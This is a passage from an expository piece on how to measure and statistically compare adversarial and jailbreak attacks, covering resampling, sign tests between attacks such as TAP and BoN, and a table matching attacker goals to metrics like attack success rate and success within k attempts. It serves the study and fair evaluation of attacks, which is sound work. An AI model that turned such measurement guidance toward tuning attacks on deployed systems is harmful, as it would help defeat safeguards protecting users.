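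Suppose a fourth attack, D, fools 78 inputs in the invented example, of which A also fools 74 and misses four. A fools six that D misses. A then ranks above D in about 68% of resamples, ties in 10% and ranks below it in 21%. A table that only listed A first and D second would make this order look far more certain than it is.

The standard error of a difference in ASR depends on how many inputs both attacks fool, as well as on each attack's total. A leads C by 20 percentage points on ASR. The standard error of this lead is 4 points if A fools every input that C does, and 7.5 points if the two overlap as little as possible. A's lead is secure in both cases. C's lead on median distance is slightly less secure, even apart from the problem with A's budget, because in about 2% of resamples C fools fewer than 50 inputs and so has no finite median.

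Published totals may not be enough to tell whether two attacks differ by more than chance, as TAP and BoN show. At five calls, TAP succeeded on 34 more requests than BoN, which is unlikely to be chance however their successes overlap. At 100 calls, BoN failed on eight requests and TAP on 17. A sign test uses only the requests on which exactly one attack succeeded, and its p-value is the probability of a split at least that uneven if each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeded. If BoN's eight failures were all among TAP's 17, the split is nine to zero and the p-value is 0.004. If none were, the split is 17 to eight and the p-value is 0.11. He and colleagues give intervals from resampling requests, but telling which case applies requires the results for each request.

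Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance for their reversal, but with 50 requests, both the 32-point lead and the 50-point lead would pass a sign test at the 5% level, regardless of how many requests both attacks succeed on. The main doubt is what caused the reversal.

Resampling inputs doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. A randomized attack may do better or worse on another run, so the evaluator should repeat it with new random seeds. Someone who searches for reversals among 11 attacks will also find some by chance, since there are 55 pairs to compare.

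### Matching the measure to the goal

Evaluators can calculate most of these measures later if they record the result, perturbation size, time and number of queries for every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their study because the existing records weren't detailed enough. With full records, an evaluator could also correct some unequal comparisons. For the jailbreak that chose from 392 responses, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting the older attack as successful if any of 392 prompts from its own search works.

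| Attacker's goal | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fool as many inputs as possible in a fixed pool | ASR over inputs, or the any-target rate for a list of classes | Which inputs count, the norm and budget, the target list |
| Make the smallest change to a typical input | Median distance, with failures counted as infinite | The full robustness curve and the query limit |
| Get many successes from an unlimited supply | Success throughput | Hardware, batch size, checking time and training time |
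| Get the most successes before a deadline | Number of successes by that time | The whole curve over time, and how fast inputs arrive |
| Get a fixed number of successes | Time or queries until that number | Pool size, the order of inputs, and how often the attack falls short |
| Reach K different classes | Attempts until the Kth class | Successes per class, whether inputs can be reused, and pools where the attack fails |
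| Send an input to whichever class someone requests | All-target rate | The rate for every class, including the lowest |
| Succeed before a limit on attempts | Success within *k* attempts | Results for each input, and whether attempts are independent |
| Fool many unseen inputs with one perturbation | Fooling rate on new inputs | The number of inputs used to make it, and results on other models |
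| Fool every member of a group with one perturbation | Share of groups fooled completely | Group size, and the average within each group |
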